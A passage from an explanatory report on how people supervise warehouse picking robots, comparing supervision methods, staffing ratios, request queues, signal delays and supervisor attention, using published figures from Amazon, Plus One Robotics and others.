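| Amazon package picking, live fleet | Over 200 million packages | 2% of picks | No rate given |
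| Amazon package picking, test cells | 2 million picks | 1.80% missed with the newer method | No rate given |
| Amazon shelf stowing | Over 500,000 stows | 14.1% of attempts, including 9.3% in which the robot kept the item | One person supplies three robots; no intervention rate given |
| Plus One | Over 2 billion picks | No rate given | About six seconds per request; no rate given |
| Figure livestream | Over 30,000 packages | None, according to the company | Presented as autonomous |

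### Four forms of supervision

| Form | What the person does | Robots per person | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each grasp | Accepts or rejects every grasp before the arm moves | About one | The robot spends most of its time waiting |
| Answering requests | Helps when the software's confidence is low | 20 to 50 at Plus One | Nobody sees a confident mistake |
| Watching many robots | Looks for trouble on several video feeds | Depends on how often they fail | The person is looking at another screen |
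| Taking over by remote control | Moves the arm directly | One at a time | The correction arrives too late |

Having a person approve every grasp would cancel most of the benefit of a fast robot. If each approval took six seconds, a robot that picks in 1.45 seconds would drop from about 2,480 picks an hour to about 480, and the person would spend 80% of their time approving grasps for that one robot.

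Answering robots' requests for help takes far less staff time. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a helper describes controlling 20 or more robots at once, and camera maker Intel RealSense's *Plus One Robotics does the heavy lifting* puts the limit at 50 robots per person. Whether 50 is realistic depends on how often robots request help, and that rate is unpublished. To estimate the workload, we can assume that each robot makes 1,500 picks an hour and that requests arrive at random.

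| Share of picks that need help | Requests per hour from 50 robots | Time the person is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 300 | 50% | 3 seconds |
| 0.72% | 540 | 90% | 27 seconds |
| 0.8% | 600 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

A small rise in the request rate can therefore slow down every robot the person helps. Requests may also come all at once, for example if a retailer switches to shiny wrapping and the new parcels reach every warehouse on the same morning. A shared cause like this uses up the person's time as well as the robots' retries.

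### Delay and attention

In robotic surgery, a surgeon normally guides one robot throughout the operation. With the experimental skull-base robot, the surgeon also holds the tool. This requires a highly trained person's full attention, which is reasonable for an operation but not for sorting parcels. Direct control also works best when the surgeon is close by, because delayed signals make the tool respond late. With a delay of a tenth of a second, a tool moving at 100 millimetres per second would travel another centimetre before it responded.

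In space operations, communication delay is unavoidable. A signal's round trip takes about half a second to a spacecraft in low orbit through a relay satellite in high orbit, about 2.6 seconds to the Moon, and between 6 and 45 minutes to Mars. When Farrell and colleagues weakened the grip in the rocket-nozzle study, the robot lost its target right after the low-force reading, so a person on Earth would probably have been too late to help. People can still approve the grasp beforehand, since a mission may make only one capture. But a rocket stage turning at 1 degree per second will turn 60 degrees while someone studies its picture for a minute.

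Delay limits remote control in warehouses too. If the network and the operator's reaction together take half a second, an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre before a correction reaches it. An operator can therefore fix a problem after the arm has stopped, but can rarely prevent a drop. Plus One's method mostly avoids this problem because the crew chief only chooses a parcel, and the robot's own software controls the motion.

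Keeping supervisors attentive is harder. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer and report its rare double jumps, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. Someone who watches 20 robots for occasional failures has a similar task, which gets harder as the robots improve and fail less often. Requests for help keep the person active, but they don't draw attention to failures the software hasn't detected.

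There is little direct evidence of how many failures such supervisors catch. Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule* says that crew chiefs often know about a problem such as a torn suction cup before the staff on site do. This is plausible, and useful if true because one torn cup can spoil thousands of picks, but it is a selling point that the company gives no count to support. People judge recordings fairly consistently when that is their only job. In the Toyota evaluation of learned policies, reviewers who rechecked trials disagreed with the recorded success or failure in only 2.3% of them. But those reviewers knew that each recording needed a verdict, while a crew chief with 20 live robots first has to notice that something has gone wrong. Neither Amazon nor Plus One appears to have published how often its staff miss failures.
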